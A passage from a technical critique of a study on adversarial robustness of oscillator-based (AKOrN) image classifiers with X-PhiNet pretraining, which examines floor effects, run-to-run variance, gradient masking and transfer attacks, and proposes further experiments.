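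Ishikawa's team describes PhiNet as robust, but means that it tolerates different weight decays and avoids collapse more reliably than SimSiam. Neither formula involves adversarial perturbations.

After pretraining, Habibi's team kept the slow encoder, added the classification head, and trained the whole network for another 400 epochs with ordinary cross-entropy. All four classifiers finish with cross-entropy, so the team's "loss" factor means an extra stage of training with a different loss.

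### The four cells

The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, under AutoAttack-rand with 20 passes per gradient.

| Encoder | Pretraining | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 82.17% | 0.31% |
| ResNet-50 | X-PhiNet | 82.04% | 0.17% |
| AKOrN | None | 84.99% | 64.98% |
| AKOrN | X-PhiNet | 86.81% | 76.63 ± 0.76% |

With the usual formulas for a two-by-two experiment, the main effects of encoder ($A$) and loss ($L$) and the interaction ($I$) are

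$$A=\tfrac12(64.67+76.46)=70.6,\qquad L=\tfrac12(-0.14+11.65)=5.8,\qquad I=76.46-64.67=11.8\ \text{points}.$$

The main effect of the loss averages a gain of 11.65 points for one encoder with almost no change for the other, so it describes neither well. Habibi and colleagues conclude that the oscillators provide the robustness and that predictive pretraining amplifies it. The numbers are consistent with that explanation, but also with a much simpler one.

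### What scores near zero can hide

If perturbations far smaller than 8/255 can make a network misclassify nearly all images, a loss function can make every one of those images harder to attack without changing robust accuracy at 8/255. Statisticians call this a floor effect.

Suppose X-PhiNet increased the smallest successful perturbation by 1/255 for every image on both encoders. If every image on ResNet-50 originally failed at 3/255 or less, all of them would now fail at 4/255 or less, and robust accuracy at 8/255 would stay at zero. If 12% of the images on AKOrN originally failed between 7/255 and 8/255, those images would now withstand 8/255, and robust accuracy would rise by 12 points. The table would show an interaction of 12 points even though the loss had increased the smallest successful perturbation equally on both encoders.

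Gupta's team saw this on ResNet-50, where clear differences between losses at 1/255 disappeared at 8/255. The two ResNet scores in Habibi's table therefore show only that X-PhiNet doesn't make ResNet-50 usefully robust at 8/255. It may still have some effect on that encoder, and it may not need oscillators to work.

The floor doesn't undermine the comparison of encoders, because the two differ by 65 points without pretraining. The ResNet-50 is a weak baseline, with a clean accuracy of 82.17% compared with the 95.4% that Gupta's team reached using the same architecture. But better standard training would hardly have changed its robust accuracy, since the ResNet-18 in the original AKOrN paper had a robust accuracy of 0.00% despite a clean accuracy of 94.41%.

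### Extra training or a better loss

The pretrained AKOrN used about 3.4 times as much training compute as the AKOrN trained with cross-entropy alone. The experiment did not include a cross-entropy-only run with equal compute, so part of the 11.65-point gain could come from longer training. If the baseline trained for 400 epochs, an equal-compute run would need about 1,340.

Extra training alone is an unlikely explanation, given the results with other pretraining losses. Before choosing X-PhiNet, Habibi's team tried three related methods on the AKOrN encoder. The last column compares robust accuracy after 400 epochs of pretraining with the 64.98% of AKOrN alone.

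| Pretraining loss | Robust, 200 epochs | Robust, 400 epochs | Change from AKOrN alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 58.57% | 46.15% | −18.83 |
| SimSiam | 68.89% | 74.80% | +9.82 |
| PhiNet | 68.79% | 76.56% | +11.58 |

BYOL pretraining also adds hundreds of epochs, yet it left the network less robust than it was without pretraining, and the longer run was worse than the shorter one. Its clean accuracy fell too, from 82.71% to 76.05%, so BYOL may have trained badly with these settings. Still, the choice of pretraining loss matters for this encoder.

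Most of the benefit doesn't depend on PhiNet's distinctive features. SimSiam, which uses only the first part of PhiNet's loss, achieves about 85% of the gain. The remaining 1.76 points could be due to chance, and SimSiam matched PhiNet after 200 epochs. Ishikawa's team also found that the two perform comparably in ordinary image classification.

Longer pretraining with X-PhiNet generally improved robust accuracy, which was 69.56% after 200 epochs and 77.66% in a single run of 700 epochs. The team does not claim that the effect extends to every predictive method.

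The original AKOrN paper has a related result with a contrastive loss. Its main convolutional network was pretrained with SimCLR for 50 epochs on Tiny ImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, and then reached 88.91% clean and 58.91% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. This network was less robust than Habibi's AKOrN without pretraining. The data, augmentation and length of training differed, so the comparison only weakly suggests that contrastive pretraining helps this encoder less.

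### Variation between runs

Only the combined network has a standard deviation, 0.76 points over five training runs. If AKOrN alone varied as little, a gain of 11.65 points would be far too large to be luck. But there is reason to doubt that these networks always vary so little. Habibi's appendix lists these runs among others, all with random starting directions, $N=2$ and 400 epochs of fine-tuning:

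| Pretraining epochs | Weight on $L_2$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.5 | 87.20% | 74.20% |
| 700 | 0.5 | 86.81% | 77.66% |
| 400 | 0.1 | 87.79% | 75.72% |
| 400 | 0.25 | 87.91% | 75.85% |
| 400 | 0.25 | 89.61% | 30.13% |

The last two runs have identical settings in every column of the original table, but their robust accuracies differ by 45.72 points. An unlisted setting may have differed, one entry may contain an error, or training may sometimes produce a model with higher clean accuracy and much less robustness. If training does vary this way, we can't tell how robust AKOrN alone usually is from a single run, or how often the combination fails from an average over five successful runs.

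The first run in the table uses the same settings as the main result, but its robust accuracy is 3.2 standard deviations below the reported average. It is also somewhat unclear which settings produced that average. The appendix gives 700 pretraining epochs in one place, but the table of settings and the published command both give 400. The main result and the 700-epoch run have the same clean accuracy, 86.81%.

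The compute estimate suggests that pretraining more likely lasted 400 epochs than 700. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so if a forward pass is one unit, ordinary training takes three units per image. X-PhiNet runs forward and backward passes on two copies of each image and only a forward pass on the original, which takes seven units. An epoch of pretraining should therefore take 7/3 ≈ 2.33 times as much compute as an ordinary one. The reported figures give a ratio of 2.35 per epoch if both stages lasted 400 epochs, but only 1.34 if pretraining lasted 700.

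If 74.20% is the more typical result for 400 epochs, the gain from pretraining shrinks from 11.65 to 9.2 points. This correction would be small compared with those due to the choice of attack.

### Which part of the encoder matters

"The architecture" is too broad a name for the cause, because most of AKOrN's design can stay in place while the robustness disappears. Changing the oscillator dimension $N$ from 2 to 4 is enough:

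| Pretraining / fine-tuning epochs | N | Updates per block | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 / 400 | 2 | 3 | 86.81% | 76.63% |
| 400 / 400 | 2 | 5 | 65.36% | 54.05% |
| 400 / 400 | 4 | 3 | 92.06% | 0.03% |
| 400 / 400 | 4 | 5 | 92.10% | 0.02% |
| 400 / 100 | 4 | 3 | 81.65% | 4.01% |
| 0 / 500 | 4 | 3 | 91.85% | 0.05% |

With $N=4$, AKOrN behaves like a ResNet. It classifies unaltered images better but has practically no robustness, with or without X-PhiNet. The crossed experiment would have shown no effect of either encoder or loss on robustness if it had used $N=4$.

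Because the number of channels stayed at 128, changing $N$ changes both the number of oscillators at each position and the number of free angles in each oscillator. With $N=2$ there are 64 oscillators, each with one free angle. With $N=4$ there are 32, each with three. Habibi's team conjectures that two-dimensional oscillators are so tightly coupled that features can't move independently in the direction an attacker wants, and that extra dimensions allow them to. They acknowledge having no theory that predicts which configurations will be robust.

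The original AKOrN paper reports the same collapse in a network that mixes convolution and attention, where robust accuracy fell from 51.56% at $N=2$ to 0.00% at $N=4$. It also reports 0.00% robust accuracy for ItrConv, which repeats its convolutions with shared weights as AKOrN does but has no oscillators. Repeated computation alone therefore doesn't make a network robust.

The most informative test removed only the projection from the update. The oscillators kept their coupling and fixed length, but robust accuracy fell from 64.9% to 0.1%, and clean accuracy rose from 84.6% to 89.9%. Neighbours pulling each other into alignment does not easily explain this result, because they still pull on each other without the projection.

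The projection could make gradients less useful to an attacker by causing updates to overshoot. If the pull on the clock hand in the earlier example is five times as strong, (3, 4), the projection leaves (0, 4), and the hand swings to 76°, past its target at 53°. The next update sends it back to 13°, even further from the target. Without the projection, the hand would move to 45°, then to 52°, and settle. When the pull is strong, the projection can therefore magnify small differences from one update to the next, and after nine such updates the gradient could be accurate only for very small changes to the image.

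We don't know whether trained networks work in this range. The original paper shows that oscillators with $N=2$ are noisy and fluctuate between consecutive steps, as expected if they overshoot. But overshooting can also occur in four dimensions, so it doesn't explain why $N=4$ fails.

Some evidence suggests that AKOrN's robustness is real. Miyato and colleagues found that adversarial examples for AKOrN at a budget of 64/255 contain changes that a person can interpret, which would be surprising if the gradients were mostly noise. They also trained ResNets on images with random noise, which lowered clean accuracy to about AKOrN's level. Those networks reached 22.3% and 25.5% robust accuracy, so strong regularisation might explain part of AKOrN's 64.9%, but not all of it.

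### A transfer attack stronger than the white-box attack

Habibi's team tested the combined network with several further attacks, but tested AKOrN by itself with only one of them, the transfer attack. For that test, they generated adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 with 100 steps of PGD and used them as inputs to the other networks.

| Attack | AKOrN alone | AKOrN with X-PhiNet |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack-rand, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 64.98% | 76.63% |
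| PGD, 100 steps, ℓ∞ 8/255 | not reported | 76.10% |
| Square Attack, ℓ∞ 8/255 | not reported | 81.81% |
| Transfer from ResNet-50, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 67.05% | 70.59% |
| PGD, 100 steps, ℓ2 0.5 | not reported | 82.11% |
| Transfer from ResNet-50, ℓ2 0.5 | 76.32% | 78.52% |

An attacker who knows the network should do at least as well as one who doesn't, because they can use the same adversarial images. But on the combined network, the transfer attack was 6.04 points stronger than AutoAttack-rand, and 3.59 points stronger than PGD in the ℓ2 test. This is a standard warning sign of gradient masking. AKOrN alone doesn't show it, since the ℓ∞ transfer attack was 2.07 points weaker than the white-box attack.

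The pattern suggests that X-PhiNet pretraining makes the gradients less useful, which would inflate the gain credited to the loss. Taking the lowest figure for each network gives

$$70.59-64.98=5.61\ \text{points}$$

instead of 11.65. The main effect of the loss falls from 5.8 to 2.7 points and the interaction from 11.8 to 5.8, while the main effect of the encoder only falls from 70.6 to 67.5.

Even 5.61 points isn't a safe estimate, because the attacks may succeed on different images. If images that a network misclassifies without any attack count as wrong throughout, AutoAttack-rand causes errors on another 10.18% of all images for the combined network, and the transfer attack on another 16.22%. The share still classified correctly under both attacks then ranges from 60.41%, if these two groups don't overlap, to 70.59%, if the second contains the first. For AKOrN alone, the same calculation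 gives between 47.04% and 64.98%. The gain from pretraining could therefore be between −4.6 and +23.5 points under just these two attacks. Results for individual images would determine the gain under both attacks without any new training.

Habibi and colleagues report the transfer result and caution that AutoAttack-rand is not a worst-case lower bound here and that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce robust accuracy further. They put more weight on two other diagnostics. Square Attack was weaker than AutoAttack-rand, as it should be when gradients are informative. Robust accuracy under PGD also fell with more steps, from 79.80% with 10 steps to 77.90% with 20, 76.51% with 50 and 76.10% with 100.

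Neither diagnostic outweighs the transfer result. Square Attack can itself be weak, for example when the model's outputs are random and it is hard to tell whether a change to the image helped. The PGD sweep shows that the gradient contains some information, but the transfer attack shows that PGD still misses many adversarial examples.

The team also tested ordinary image corruptions, such as blur, fog and noise. Pretraining raised AKOrN's average accuracy on these from 80.69% to 82.61%, and accuracy improved for all 15 types. But clean accuracy rose by almost the same amount. Corruption lowered AKOrN's accuracy by 4.30 points without pretraining and 4.20 with it, so the predictive loss made the classifier more accurate overall without making it noticeably more resistant to corruption.

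### Lessons from other randomised and dynamical defences

Habibi's team claims a lead of 5.34 points among randomised defences by comparing its 76.63% with the 71.29% that DiffPure, the diffusion-based purifier, scored under AutoAttack-rand. The DiffPure figure is a poor reference because later attacks have pushed it much lower. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, DiffPure scored 63.60% under AutoAttack and only 46.84% under PGD with averaged gradients. That paper recommends averaged PGD over AutoAttack for purification defences, and uses 200 steps with 20 passes per gradient. Habibi's PGD used at most 100 steps with five passes, which doubles the noise in each gradient.

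AutoAttack-rand can also greatly overstate robustness, because it accepts an image as robust after a single correct classification, which may be due to chance. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) evaluated each candidate 20 times instead, and the measured accuracy of diffusion-based defences fell by up to 10 points.

Randomness is probably not the main issue for AKOrN, though. One run in Habibi's sweep used fixed starting directions and still scored 76.81%, with 85.25% clean accuracy. This result is useful because a deterministic network avoids the problems of averaging and lucky passes, and can be tested with all four attacks in the standard AutoAttack.

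Standard AutoAttack wouldn't be conclusive either. The journal version of *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, 2025) reports a randomised ensemble with 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the full AutoAttack at 8/255, which an adaptive attack reduced to 18.2%.

Neural ODEs, which compute features by solving a differential equation, offer a closer precedent. *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized Neural ODE Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* describes a ResNet with a neural ODE block in place of its first layer. It kept 62.35% accuracy under 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.031, well above the 45.24% of a comparable ResNet trained with TRADES. The paper attributes the advantage to solvers that adjust their step size, which masks the gradients PGD needs. An attack with a different loss and a gradient-free attack both got past the masking. AKOrN makes a fixed number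 of updates, so it can't have this particular fault, but the example shows that robustness caused by the solver can be mistaken for an effect of stable dynamics.

No other group appears to have published a re-evaluation of Habibi's classifier by early December 2026. The team has released its code, so outside researchers can run one.

### Experiments that would decide the matter

New attacks should come before new training, since they could change every AKOrN cell. The deterministic network is the best one to attack first. The attack could leave the forward pass unchanged and drop the projection only when computing gradients, as in BPDA. If the projection masks the gradient, this attack should do much better than AutoAttack. Another option is to start PGD from the images that transferred from ResNet-50, or to make transfer images on a more similar model, such as AKOrN with $N=4$ or without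 the projection. The same attacks should be run on AKOrN with and without pretraining, with results recorded for each image.

A few extra cells would then separate the remaining explanations:

| Extra cell | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| AKOrN with cross-entropy for about 1,340 epochs | The gain comes from extra compute |
| ResNet-50 with and without X-PhiNet, at budgets from 0.25/255 to 2/255 | X-PhiNet also helps ResNet-50, but the floor hides it |
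| Noise-trained ResNet with and without X-PhiNet, at 8/255 | The same, at the usual budget |
| ItrConv with X-PhiNet | Repeated computation is enough once the loss is right |
| AKOrN with $N=4$ and 256 channels | Robustness depends on the number of oscillators, not their dimension |

The noise-trained ResNet is especially useful because its robust accuracy, about 25%, can either rise or fall. If X-PhiNet raised it by several points, the loss would work without oscillators, and much of the reported interaction would be a floor effect.

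Each cell also needs about five training runs, with every result published, including failures. A second run near 30% would matter more than a more precise average, because someone who trains this classifier once needs to know how likely it is to be robust.
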